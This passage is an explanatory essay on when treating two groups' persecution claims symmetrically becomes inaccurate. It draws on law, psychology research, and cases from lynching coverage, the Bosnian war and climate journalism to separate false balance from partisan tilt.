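# When treating two sides' claims of persecution symmetrically becomes inaccurate

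## What are two groups claiming when each says it is persecuted?

In many ethnic, religious and political conflicts, each side says it is the persecuted one. Courts, historians and journalists have long had to weigh these claims, and people now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about them. An answer can mislead by presenting the claims as equally well supported when they are not, or by siding with one group more than the evidence justifies.

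In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that the Hill and Valley communities in her province both say they are persecuted, and asks which one really is. The assistant says that both have suffered and that the answer depends on one's perspective. She replies that arsonists burned 300 Valley homes last year and only 20 Hill homes, and asks what perspective has to do with it.

If her figures are right, they rule out some answers. They are not enough to settle the question, because "we are persecuted" combines several claims, and a count of burned homes is evidence about only some of them.

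### Six parts of the claim

| Part | In the invented case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Did the fires happen, and did people lose their homes? | Facts |
| How much | How many homes, out of how many, over what period? | Facts, after a decision about what to count |
| Who did it | Did the other community set the fires, or a militia, or the police? | Facts |
| Targeting | Did the arsonists pick the houses because of who lived in them? | Facts about motive, mostly by inference |
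| Comparison | Did the Valley suffer more than the Hill? | Facts where the harms are alike, values where they differ |
| Label | Does the burning amount to "persecution"? | A definition, applied to the facts |

Comparing counts is often harder than it looks, because the result depends on the populations and the period used. If the Valley has 300,000 people and the Hill has 2,000, the Valley's 300 burned homes come to one per thousand residents, while the Hill's 20 come to ten per thousand. Starting the count thirty years earlier might reverse the totals. None of these choices is dishonest, but spokesmen for each side will usually prefer the one that helps them.

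The user has also assumed that each community burned the other's houses. A militia hostile to both, or a government that wanted the land, might have done it, in which case the harm is real but the accusation against the neighbours is false.

Targeting means harming people because they belong to a group, as distinct from harm that happens to fall on its members. Whether it occurred is a question of fact, but the answer depends on motive, which investigators have to infer from orders, slogans, the choice of victims and which houses were left standing. The amount of harm can be a poor guide to motive. Suppose 300 Valley homes burned because they were built of timber and stood near a fuel depot that looters set alight, while the 20 Hill homes each had a slur painted on the door the night before they burned. The evidence of targeting would be stronger for the Hill homes, even though fewer of them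 burned.

Comparing the harms two groups have suffered is a factual matter when the harms are of the same kind. If one community has lost ten lives and the other has lost its schools and the public use of its language, the comparison requires a judgment about how much each loss matters, which measurement can't settle. People who agree on every event can still disagree about that judgment because their values differ.

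### What the law means by persecution

The label is where definitions do most of the work. Two branches of international law use the word "persecution", for different purposes.

Refugee law uses the term "persecution" to decide whom a state must protect. Article 1A(2) of the 1951 Refugee Convention covers people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution there because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Decision-makers assess what would probably happen to the applicant on return, and a risk to one person is enough. The Convention does not define persecution. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, treaties often mention persecution, but the first legal definition came with the statute of the International Criminal Court. States adopted the statute in 1998, and it took effect in 2002.

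Criminal law uses the word "persecution" to decide whom to punish. The International Criminal Court's statute treats persecution as a crime against humanity and defines it as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", in breach of international law, because of a group's identity. Hathaway and Kiernan (2026), in *Queering the Crime of Persecution*, stress that the perpetrator commits two wrongs by taking away the victims' rights and singling them out because of who they are. The full test is much narrower than this definition suggests. Under the statutory text in the University of Nottingham's *Persecution*, the conduct must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and it must be connected with another act the article lists, such as murder or deportation, or with another crime within the court's jurisdiction. Under the elements set out by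 the Case Matrix Network, the perpetrator must also have meant to deprive people severely of their rights.

So the same fire can be persecution in one branch of law and fall short in the other. A Valley farmer whose neighbours burned her out because of her faith, and would do it again while the police looked on, may have a good claim to asylum. A prosecutor might still fail to show that the arson belonged to a systematic attack. Everyday speech is looser than either, and people use "persecution" for discrimination, ridicule or a loss of standing. When one person uses the word in that sense and another answers with the criminal test, they may have no disagreement about events at all. (Disputes over the word "genocide" often have this shape too.)

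The legal meanings also change over time. Oosterveld (2007) writes that refugee law has recognised gender-related persecution since 1985, and that this influenced the drafters who put gender on the International Criminal Court's list of grounds. But both refugee law and international criminal law still require a link between the harm and the victims' identity. A community that has suffered terribly from harm nobody aimed at it has therefore not been persecuted under either.

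### Equal treatment and equal conclusions

An answer shows *false balance* when it presents two claims as equally supported although the evidence for them is clearly unequal. The assistant's first reply may do this, if the records support the user's account and the two communities are similar in size. An answer shows *partisan tilt* when it favours one side's claims beyond what the evidence supports, whether through content, emphasis, sourcing or wording. An answer that quoted only Valley organisations, or wrote of "atrocities" in the Valley and "incidents" on the Hill, would be tilted even if every number in it were correct.

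*Viewpoint neutrality* means treating people and value positions alike whichever side they belong to. For example, a Hill resident and a Valley resident who each want help with a petition should get the same help. *Factual calibration* means stating each factual claim with the confidence the evidence warrants. People often conflate the two as "fairness", but an assistant can be neutral between the two petitioners while telling both that the records show many more fires in the Valley.

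Much of the argument about balance depends on the difference between equal standards and equal verdicts. *Equal standards* means applying the same tests of evidence to both sides' claims, so if police reports count as proof of arson in the Valley, they also count on the Hill. *Equal verdicts* means reaching the same conclusion about both claims, whatever the evidence. Equal standards lead to equal verdicts only when the evidence is equal, so anyone who promises equal verdicts before examining the evidence is not applying equal standards.

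### Why both sides believe it

When two groups each say they are persecuted, one of them is sometimes lying. But psychologists have found many factors that would lead both groups to make the claim without lying.

*When Suffering Begets Suffering* (2012), by Noor, Shnabel and colleagues, reviews research on "competitive victimhood", a group's effort to establish that it has suffered more, or more unjustly, than its opponent. One mechanism it describes is moral typecasting, the tendency to see each party to a wrong as either acting or suffering, but not both. In experiments by Gray and Wegner, participants held a person less responsible for stealing a car if they had learned that the person was unusually sensitive to pain. They also judged people who had behaved badly to be less sensitive to pain, though the two aren't necessarily connected. Someone who reasons this way about a conflict will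 look for a single "real" victim and will already have one side in mind.

Memory and perspective have the same effect. Victims of a wrong tend to overstate how severe and unjustified it was, while perpetrators understate both, even after researchers adjust for the severity of the act. After years of mutual violence, every community contains people who remember as victims and people who remember as perpetrators, but its public history tends to be built from the injuries it received. Much of this evidence comes from quarrels between individuals. Applying it to whole peoples is an inference, which Noor and colleagues consider likely to hold.

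They also distinguish five dimensions of suffering over which groups compete: physical, material, cultural, psychological, and the legitimacy of the suffering, meaning how unjust it was. Two groups can therefore both be right if each has a different dimension in mind. They give Chile as an extreme example. Under Augusto Pinochet's military rule, most of the violence targeted the political Left, yet the Right still points to guerrilla attacks, assassinations, and the property it lost through the reforms of Salvador Allende's earlier socialist government. Those losses were real, but they cannot show that the Right suffered as much as the Left, which is a separate part of the claim.

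Claiming victimhood also unites a group, excuses its own violence, deflects demands for compensation and attracts outside support. Some leaders make the claim for these benefits while their followers may fully believe it, and calculated and sincere claims look much the same to outsiders.

Much of the survey evidence comes from Northern Ireland. The conflict there between Protestants, who mostly want to remain in the United Kingdom, and Catholics, who mostly want a united Ireland, killed nearly 4,000 people in a population of 1.7 million. Noor, Brown and Prentice (2008), in *Precursors and mediators of Intergroup Reconciliation in Northern Ireland*, surveyed 181 Catholic and 137 Protestant students in 2004, six years after the peace agreement. To measure competitive victimhood, they asked students to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements, including one that their own community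 had suffered more harm than the other. Students who agreed more tended to be less willing to forgive the other community (a correlation of −0.35) and more likely to see their own side's past violence as justified (+0.42).

These correlations are moderate and leave the direction of cause open. A model in which strong group loyalty and distrust lead to competitive victimhood fitted the data nearly as well as one in which competitive victimhood leads to them, although it explained much less of the variation in forgiveness. The average score was 3.68, a little under the midpoint of the scale, but it pools the two communities. Catholics might have agreed fairly strongly while Protestants disagreed, or the reverse, or most people on both sides might have been lukewarm. The survey therefore shows what tends to go with the belief that one's own side suffered more, but not that both communities held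 that belief.

A related paper, *On positive psychological outcomes* (Noor, Brown and colleagues, 2008), found a stronger link between competitive victimhood and forgiveness, with a correlation of −0.51 among both 309 students in Northern Ireland and 480 in Chile. In Chile, when the analysis controlled for trust, empathy and identity, the link held only for students on the Left. The researchers suggest that the facts of the Pinochet years leave the Right little room to dispute who did the harm. The method is limited because the questionnaire measures whether people hold a belief, not whether it is true. A Chilean leftist who agrees that "people from the left suffered more" gets a high score for competitive victimhood, even though the statement is, on the evidence, correct.

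An experiment by Hewstone and colleagues, which Noor, Brown and Prentice recount, comes closer to isolating bias because the researchers controlled the facts. They gave Northern Irish students descriptions of a paramilitary attack and varied the perpetrator's religion, intention and motive. Students who identified strongly with their own community clearly favoured it when assigning blame. Such attitudes also cause practical problems outside the laboratory. Jankowitz's *Socio-political implications of exclusive intergroup perceptions of victims* describes a politicised "victim culture" in Northern Ireland in which it became difficult even to identify the victims and their needs.

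### When one group's gain looks like the other's loss

Paired claims also arise without armed conflict. In 2011 the psychologists Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers published *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing* (in a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other must lose). They asked a national sample of Americans, 209 of them White, to rate how far Black people and White people had each been victims of discrimination in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. White respondents saw bias against Black people falling over the decades and bias against White people rising. For the 2000s, they rated anti-White bias as the greater of the two on average.

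If people see fairness as a fixed quantity, they will see each improvement in another group's position as something taken from their own group. That would explain how they can sincerely complain of persecution when they have suffered no new injury.

The headline finding needs correcting, though. Zigerell (2021), in *Perceived Discrimination against Black Americans and White Americans*, looked at three other surveys. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, 10% of White respondents in 2012 and 7% in 2016 rated discrimination against White people as greater than discrimination against Black people. In a 2017 online survey that asked for a direct comparison, 12% of 359 White respondents chose White Americans as the more frequent victims, 43% chose Black Americans, and 42% thought both groups were victims equally often. Zigerell suspects that the design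 of the 2011 questionnaire affected its results, because people who rate a group decade by decade may compare each answer with their previous one instead of comparing the two groups. The surveys do not directly test this plausible explanation, but the small minorities they found are hard to reconcile with the idea that White Americans in general think they face more discrimination than Black Americans do. When researchers repeated the original survey nearly a decade later, conservative White Americans rated anti-White bias as greater, but liberal and moderate White Americans did not.

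The 2016 answers also varied by institution. 1% of White respondents thought the police treated Black people better than White people, but 23% thought the federal government did. A person could sincerely give either answer to "who faces more discrimination?", depending on which institution came to mind.

### Why both sides call the same account biased

Users who are unhappy with an answer often call it biased, but such complaints are not a reliable sign of error. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. American television news gave much of its attention to how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of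 this coverage, in six segments from the three main networks. Of these students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. Most watched in small groups that included people with different views.

| Judgement of the same 36 minutes | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
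| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought the programmes favoured the other. This is the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Vallone and colleagues found two sources. First, the camps disagreed about what a fair account would contain. Before the screening, pro-Israeli students had assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre and pro-Arab students 57%, so a programme somewhere in between would seem distorted to both. Second, they disagreed about what the programmes had contained, giving different estimates of favourable and unfavourable references. When the researchers adjusted statistically for how differently the camps perceived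 the content, the disagreement about bias shrank but stayed large, so both sources seem to have mattered.

Within each camp, the students who rated themselves best informed saw the most bias against their side. They may have known more facts that the programmes left out, but they also cared more about the conflict. The effects of knowledge and concern are hard to separate in these data.

The neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli ones on every measure, but the researchers advise against using them to decide which camp was right. American opinion at the time generally leaned towards Israel, so "neutral" students may have leaned that way too, and the better-informed neutrals' answers fell midway between the camps. The experiment shows that at least one camp misjudged the programmes, but it had no independent measure of how fair the coverage was, so it can't show which camp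 did, or whether both did.

The effect also doesn't appear in every dispute. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% thought the media had been fair to Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. In follow-up studies after the election, which used particular articles and mostly lukewarm supporters, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias. The effect seems to require strong feeling, which is common in disputes about persecution.

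The Beirut experiment also gives no support to the claim, sometimes made, that complaints from both sides prove an account is balanced. Partisans who think the truth lies wholly with their own side will object to almost any account in between, whether it sits at the midpoint or well to one side of it. Some complaints are correct, and Vallone and colleagues remark that the media are presumably guilty some of the time. To find out which complaints are correct, somebody has to check the coverage against the events.

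A Valley resident's evident sincerity is likewise good evidence of what she believes, and perhaps of what she has lived through, but poor evidence of who set the fires on the Hill or how the two communities' losses compare. The user's word "really" creates another problem, because it implies that there can be only one victim. Most of the six parts can be true of both communities. Both can have lost homes, and arsonists can have chosen both sets of homes because of who lived there. The comparison of losses is the only part that can be true of at most one community. As Noor and colleagues point out, even where one side in a violent conflict has lost more, the other has almost always suffered severely too, and an answer can acknowledge both sides' suffering without calling the losses equal.

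## How did journalists learn that balance can mislead?

American reporters came to rely on balance to handle rival claims of persecution. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes the media scholar Robert Entman, who defined balance as presenting the views of legitimate spokespersons for each side of a dispute and giving the sides "roughly equal attention". According to a reminiscence quoted by Nieman Lab (2012), Adolph Ochs, who bought the *New York Times* in 1896, thought a responsible newspaper should report every side and "let the reader decide the truth". But reporters are usually better placed to decide than readers, because they can at least call people and ask for documents.

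### What balance does for a reporter

Tuchman's *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), a sociological study of newsrooms, explains why balance suited reporters. They work to deadlines, and a mistake can bring a libel suit or a reprimand from an editor. Quoting other people instead of giving an opinion protects them from both.

In one of Tuchman's examples, a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a type of missile. The reporter can't check this before the paper goes to press, so he quotes the senator and then finds an official who says the opposite. He still doesn't know which is right, but he can defend the story against a complaint from either, because both men did say what the paper printed. Tuchman calls this a ritual because following the procedure counts as objectivity whether or not it brings anyone closer to the facts.

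Boykoff and Boykoff cite the communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who call balance "a surrogate for validity checks" for reporters with neither the time nor the expertise to test a claim. An essay in the Columbia Journalism Review says more bluntly that objectivity "excuses lazy reporting", but grants that stories setting out the terms of a debate have some value.

A reporter who can't tell who is right but picks a side anyway will often pick wrongly, and will tend to favour people like himself. Balance limits that damage, but it does harm when the reporter could examine the evidence and quotes the other side instead.

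### Lynching and the tallies of Ida B. Wells

In the late nineteenth century, white mobs in the United States murdered more than a thousand Black people in the worst five years alone. Black Americans said the mobs were terrorising them because of their race. The mobs' defenders also claimed victimhood, saying that Black men were raping white women and that lynching was the response.

The historian David Mindich examined how the press covered lynching in *Just the Facts* (1998). He told the history programme BackStory, in *Reports of Strange Fruit*, that the established papers of the 1890s were losing readers to sensational rivals and said their objectivity set them apart. Yet the elite press typically presented lynchings as morally ambiguous, according to a summary of Mindich's book in *The dark history of how false balance journalism enabled lynching*, an article from the left-leaning news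 site ThinkProgress. Papers would deplore the mob's lawlessness and then the crime that had supposedly provoked it.

Ida B. Wells, a Black journalist from Mississippi who edited a newspaper in Memphis, checked the second half of that account. In March 1892 a Memphis mob had killed three men she knew. They ran a grocery that competed with a white-owned one, and nobody had accused them of rape. Wells went through the annual lists of lynchings that the *Chicago Tribune* compiled and counted what the victims had been accused of. In *A Red Record* (1895) she reported the result for 1892:

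| Accusation against the 160 Black people lynched in 1892 | Number |
|---|---|
| Murder | 58 |
| Rape | 46 |
| Attempted rape | 11 |
| Everything else, including robbery, arson, "race prejudice" and no stated cause | 45 |

Only 57 of the 160, or 36%, had been accused of rape or attempted rape, and many of those accusations never reached a court. In June 1892, for example, a mob in Port Jervis, 65 miles from New York City, fought off the police and lynched a Black man accused of assaulting a young white woman, as Literary Hub's *How Ida B. Wells Campaigned to Expose the Lies Behind the Lynchings* recounts.

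The tally counted accusations, so it couldn't show who was guilty. But if nearly two-thirds of the victims were not accused of rape, then rape could not explain lynching in general, even if every accusation were true. Its source, the *Tribune*, was a white-owned paper, so opponents could not easily dismiss the lists as a Black campaigner's invention.

Wells was openly an activist, which many newsrooms today would consider disqualifying, but the Centre for Free Expression's *What Ida B. Wells can teach journalists about value objectivity* (2023) points out that she repeatedly stressed the impartiality of her reports. The *New York Times* nevertheless called her "slanderous and nasty-minded", in a sentence that also included a racial insult and assumed the accused men were guilty.

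False balance was only part of what went wrong in newspaper coverage of lynching. The sociologist Charles Seguin, whose work The Society Pages summarises, found racist language in lynching reports from both Northern and Southern papers. The coverage appeared to treat the lynching and the victim's alleged crime as two wrongs, but often the only evidence of the crime was the mob's word. Stricter balance might have improved the coverage, since a reporter who sought out the dead man's family would at least have heard that the accusation was disputed.

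### "All sides are guilty" in Bosnia

A century later, the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina (1992–1995) was fought among Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim. Leaders of each group said their own people were the victims. Many foreign officials replied that all sides were guilty, and news reports repeated the phrase. Lewis MacKenzie, a Canadian general who had commanded United Nations troops in Sarajevo, told the US Congress in 1993 that dealing with Bosnia was like dealing with three serial killers, one who had killed fifteen people, one ten and one five. He acknowledged that the numbers were unequal but treated the difference as unimportant.

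The press as a whole did not report the war this way. Roy Gutman of *Newsday* and Ed Vulliamy of the *Guardian* exposed Serb-run detention camps in the summer of 1992, and much later coverage was sympathetic to the Bosniaks. The criticism applies more to the officials, and to the reports that repeated their statements without checking them, than to the correspondents on the ground.

Two groups of researchers have since counted the dead by name. The Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo compiled the *Bosnian Book of the Dead*. Two demographers who worked on the records of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Jan Zwierzchowski and Ewa Tabeau, published a separate estimate in 2010.

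| Group | Share of population, 1991 | Civilians killed (*Book of the Dead*) | Civilians killed (tribunal demographers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 43% | 31,107 (81%) | 25,609 (70%) |
| Serbs | 31% | 4,178 (11%) | 7,480 (20%) |
| Croats | 17% | 2,484 (6%) | 1,675 (5%) |

Both counts show that Bosniak civilians were killed at a much higher rate than Serb civilians. The first gives about 16 Bosniak and 3 Serb civilians killed per thousand of each group's 1991 population, and the second about 13 and 5. The counts differ considerably on Serb civilians, probably because many men fought near their own homes, which makes it hard to say who was a civilian. Both put the total number of dead, including soldiers, at around 100,000. Supporters of the Bosniak side had been quoting the widely used wartime figure of 200,000 or more, so careful counting halved their total, but the disproportion remained.

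Deaths by group do not show who did the killing or why. In 1994 a United Nations Commission of Experts found that all parties had committed grave breaches of the laws of war, but that there was no factual basis for "moral equivalence" between them. Serb forces had pursued ethnic cleansing, the forced removal of other groups from territory, as a policy. Croat forces had done the same in some areas. Forces of the mainly Bosniak government had committed serious crimes but had not run campaigns of ethnic cleansing. In 1995 the *New York Times* reported a CIA assessment that Serbs had carried out 90% of the ethnic cleansing. That figure is weaker evidence than a judgment that defendants could contest in court, but the tribunal's judgments support the same conclusion. The tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić of persecuting Bosniaks and Croats across much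 of the country, and of genocide at Srebrenica, where their forces killed some 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995.

Courts also convicted people of crimes against Serbs and Croats. In 1998 the tribunal convicted three men over the killing and torture of Serb prisoners at Čelebići, where Bosniak and Croat forces ran a camp. In a Bosnian court, a former soldier of the government army pleaded guilty to taking part in the killing of Croat civilians and prisoners in the village of Trusina in 1993. A Serb who lost her brother at Čelebići can truthfully say that his captors killed him because he was a Serb, and an account that left this out would be biased.

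"All sides committed crimes" is therefore correct, but it misleads someone who asks which group was being driven out, because it suggests an equal verdict that the evidence rules out. Christiane Amanpour of CNN drew the lesson from the war that objectivity means giving every side a hearing, not treating every side as equal. Martin Bell of the BBC went further and called for a "journalism of attachment" that would not stand neutrally between good and evil. The journalist Mick Hume objected in 1997 that such reporters had turned themselves into crusaders. Amanpour's version is easier to defend because it applies equal standards without promising equal verdicts, whereas Bell's requires the reporter to know in advance which side is good.

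### What changed in climate coverage

These two cases rest on examples, which can't show how common false balance was. To measure that, researchers need many articles and an agreed account of the facts to compare them with. Disputes about persecution seldom have such an account, but climate science does, which is why the best-known measurements come from that field.

Boykoff and Boykoff read a sample of 636 stories from the 3,543 they found on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, excluding editorials and letters. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming, and 53% of those gave roughly equal attention to the view that it was and the view that natural fluctuations could explain everything. In 1988 and 1989 most stories had emphasised the human contribution. Equal attention became common from 1990, as the issue grew more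 political and a small group of sceptical scientists became regular sources.

Some of those sceptics had organised support. In 1998 someone leaked a plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit and train scientists who doubted the prevailing view, with a media budget of $600,000. One of the plan's measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. When reporters are known to print two sides, a group can get its claim into the news by presenting it as the other side.

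The study has two weaknesses. First, it treats the scientific consensus as equally firm throughout. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, was certain only that emissions would warm the planet, and it said the warming observed so far could be largely natural. Some of the "balanced" stories of the early 1990s were therefore closer to the science than the headline figure suggests. Second, the study counts balance about policy as bias. Among 367 stories on what to do about warming, 78% gave similar attention to cautious and urgent measures, or to voluntary and mandatory ones, and Boykoff and Boykoff call this coverage seriously deficient. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) rightly objects that this conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can say how much warming a policy would prevent, but whether the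 benefit is worth the cost also depends on values, so reporters have good reason to present both sides of that question.

A later study, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), found very different press coverage. It sampled 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently, and 2,662 articles dealt with the causes of climate change.

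| How the article presented the human contribution | 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| As established or better supported | 41% | 90% |
| As one of two roughly equal views | 53% | 6% |
| As doubtful or negligible | 6% | 4% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The later study covers more countries and includes opinion pieces and letters, whose writers have no duty to be balanced. But the change is too large for these differences to explain, and it also appears in the two newspapers that both studies covered: the *New York Times* scored 91% for accuracy in the later period and the *Washington Post* 94%. Progress was uneven elsewhere, with Canada's *National Post* scoring 71% and the *Toronto Star* 97%. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, shortly after hackers published climate scientists' emails and sceptics alleged misconduct.

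McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to stop saying that balance still dominates climate coverage. Their figures show that newsroom practice can change within about a decade, but not why it did. Criticism of false balance was spreading, but the scientific evidence was also getting stronger, and a reporter in 2015 had less excuse for presenting the science as evenly split than one in 1992.

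### The amended rules

Editors responded to such failures by qualifying balance instead of abolishing it. Three versions are in wide use.

British broadcasters must show *due impartiality*. The regulator Ofcom's code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters do not have to divide time equally or represent every argument. The BBC's guidelines ask for "due weight" to the main strands of argument. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, just as they would not invite someone to deny the result of a football match.

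The word "due" leaves a lot to the editor's judgment. Hughes and colleagues (2023) studied how the BBC covered a Conservative promise of 40 new hospitals in the 2019 election campaign. The BBC's main television bulletin set the claim against Labour's rebuttal, while its fact-checkers reported online that the government was not building 40 hospitals. Both teams worked under the same guidelines. The researchers suspect that fear of seeming partial, the motive Tuchman described, kept the finding out of the more prominent programme.

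Wikipedia's editors follow a rule of *due weight*. Articles should represent the significant views in reliable published sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. Popularity among the public or among Wikipedia's volunteers does not count, and a tiny minority's view may get no mention at all in a general article. This is easier to apply than a broadcaster's "due", because editors who disagree can look up the sources and count. (Both rules have since become the subject of political disputes of their own.)

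*Weight-of-evidence reporting*, which Dunwoody proposed to journalists in 2005, means describing both positions and saying how much evidence or expert agreement supports each. It suits reporters who can't judge a question themselves but can find out where most of the evidence lies. Dunwoody and a colleague later suggested "weight of experts" as a more accurate name, because in practice reporters mostly convey how many specialists agree.

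Ida B. Wells's case shows why that difference matters. An editor in 1894 who weighted views by their prominence in respected newspapers, or by polling the recognised authorities of the day, would have sided against her. Only an editor who looked at the tally itself would have got the answer right. Rules that weight views by their support among sources or experts are only as reliable as those sources and experts, and in a conflict between groups, most of them may belong to one side.

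### Reconciling balance with reliability

In 2020, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken wrote about science reporting, starting from two ideals that many journalists hold at once. Under *Balanced Reporting*, reporters should present opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them. Under *Reliable Reporting*, they should present the most reliably based hypotheses and avoid the others. They can't do both when one hypothesis is far better supported.

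Gerken thinks both ideals are faulty as they stand, whereas some critics would simply drop balance. Balanced Reporting presents unequal claims as equals. The second half of Reliable Reporting is too strict, because it rules out untested new hypotheses, unlikely alternative explanations that are still worth checking, and questions that a minority is well placed to raise but lacks the resources to investigate. This last point applies well beyond science. Before anyone had counted the cases, Black Southerners' accounts of why mobs killed were a hypothesis of this kind, and an editor who applied the standard strictly would have excluded them.

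Scientific support comes in degrees, and scientists can usually state their reasons, so a reporter can say how strong the support for each claim is and what it consists of. Gerken relies on this in his amended principle, *Epistemically Balanced Reporting*, under which she should report opposing hypotheses "in a manner that reflects the nature and strength" of the scientific justification for each, whenever feasible. He amends Reliable Reporting in the same way, so that the two ideals no longer conflict. A reporter should favour the best-supported hypothesis by indicating how strong its support is, and she may mention weaker ones if she does the same for them.

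One of his examples is a CNN report on a study that found that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella does not cause autism. The report mentions the 1998 paper that claimed a link, but explains that it was based on 12 children whose details the lead author had misrepresented. It then quotes a doctor who points to 17 earlier studies in seven countries, covering hundreds of thousands of children. Readers learn about both positions and can see why they aren't equal, which they couldn't if the report had said only that most experts reject the link.

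The principle applies only to views that a reporter chooses to mention. A story about earthquakes can ignore the flat-Earth theory, but a reporter who brings it up has to say that it has no support. Gerken also admits that reporters may not understand the evidence or have room to explain it, and that readers with a stake in the answer may resist it. Nobody had tested his principles directly when he wrote, so he relied on experiments about related kinds of explanation to argue that the principles would work on readers.

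Much of this carries over to claims of persecution, because burial records and court judgments also differ in strength, and a reporter can describe them. But Gerken can assume that science is the most reliable way to answer a scientific question. In a conflict, the police who investigate the fires may belong to one of the communities, so a reporter has to judge the investigators before using their findings. His principle also applies only to the factual parts of the claim, not to how to weigh unlike losses.

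### When disagreement is evidence

Readers and reporters often feel that if two sides keep arguing, each must have a point. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey analysed this habit in 2022 under the name "bothsiderism". In their example, Hector believes in twelve gods and Xena in none. Janus overhears them arguing and concludes that there are about six, because he supposes that the truth lies in the middle.

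They divide the reasoning into two steps. First, Janus takes the persistent disagreement as a sign that the evidence must be mixed or incomplete. Then he concludes that he should be cautious, which might mean splitting the difference, suspending judgment or keeping the discussion open. They call this an error of "meta-argument" because Janus reasons about other people's arguments and never looks at the evidence on gods. The first step fails when something else explains the disagreement better, such as bad faith or incompetence on one side.

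At her 2020 confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court, for example, Amy Coney Barrett agreed that smoking causes cancer but would not say whether climate change was happening, calling it "a very contentious matter of public debate". She also said that judges should not express views on public policy. That is a better reason, though Aikin and Casey doubt that it extends to basic scientific facts.

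The habit also rewards bad behaviour. If Hector knows that Janus will split the difference, he can claim twenty-four gods and get his twelve. A spokesman who expects reporters to settle on a midpoint has the same reason to double his side's death toll. A party with no new evidence can also keep a question open by continuing to object, which usually helps whoever benefits from the status quo.

Aikin and Casey think that appeals to both sides are sometimes justified. Disagreement is informative when the people who disagree are competent, have examined the evidence and would change their minds if it pointed the other way. Suppose two independent forensic teams inspect the same burned houses in the Valley, and one finds arson while the other finds an electrical fault. A reporter who can't assess their methods should say the cause is uncertain. If the disagreement is between the Valley's spokesman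 and the Hill's, the reporter learns much less about the fires from it, because each man would probably have said the same thing whatever the cause.

Compromise can also be reasonable when the question is what to do. Two communities with one rebuilding fund may sensibly split it, though compromise can't settle who lit the fires. A reporter also has good reason to ask the accused side for its account before publishing, whatever she expects to find, because the Hill's spokesman may have a fire inspector's report that she has never seen.

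## What does false balance do to readers?

The climate studies counted how often newspapers gave unequal claims equal space, but didn't measure whether readers believed anything false as a result. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and compare their beliefs afterwards. Most of these experiments concern science, where researchers can say in advance which side most experts support.

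Studies usually report how large an effect is. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor accounts for, so 0.03 means about 3%.

### What readers infer about the experts

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. The first gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, the second gave only claims against, the third gave only claims for, and the fourth covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

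The proposed explanation is that readers who can't judge the medical evidence treat the two quoted sides as a sample of expert opinion, infer that the experts disagree, and become less certain as a result. A companion experiment on 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), used the same four-way design and found that the balanced article also made students less inclined to vaccinate their future children. Dolan's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (2025) describes recent support for a similar mechanism in climate change. Brief exposure to misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker belief and less support for action.

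Other early results were mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee, adding a dissenting expert's comment to a news story did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was, but mentioning studies with opposite results did. In 2012, Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of articles and found that disagreement between the articles raised uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

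### When readers know the true count

Readers of a balanced article might misjudge the expert consensus because nobody has told them how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ruled out that explanation by giving all participants the numbers.

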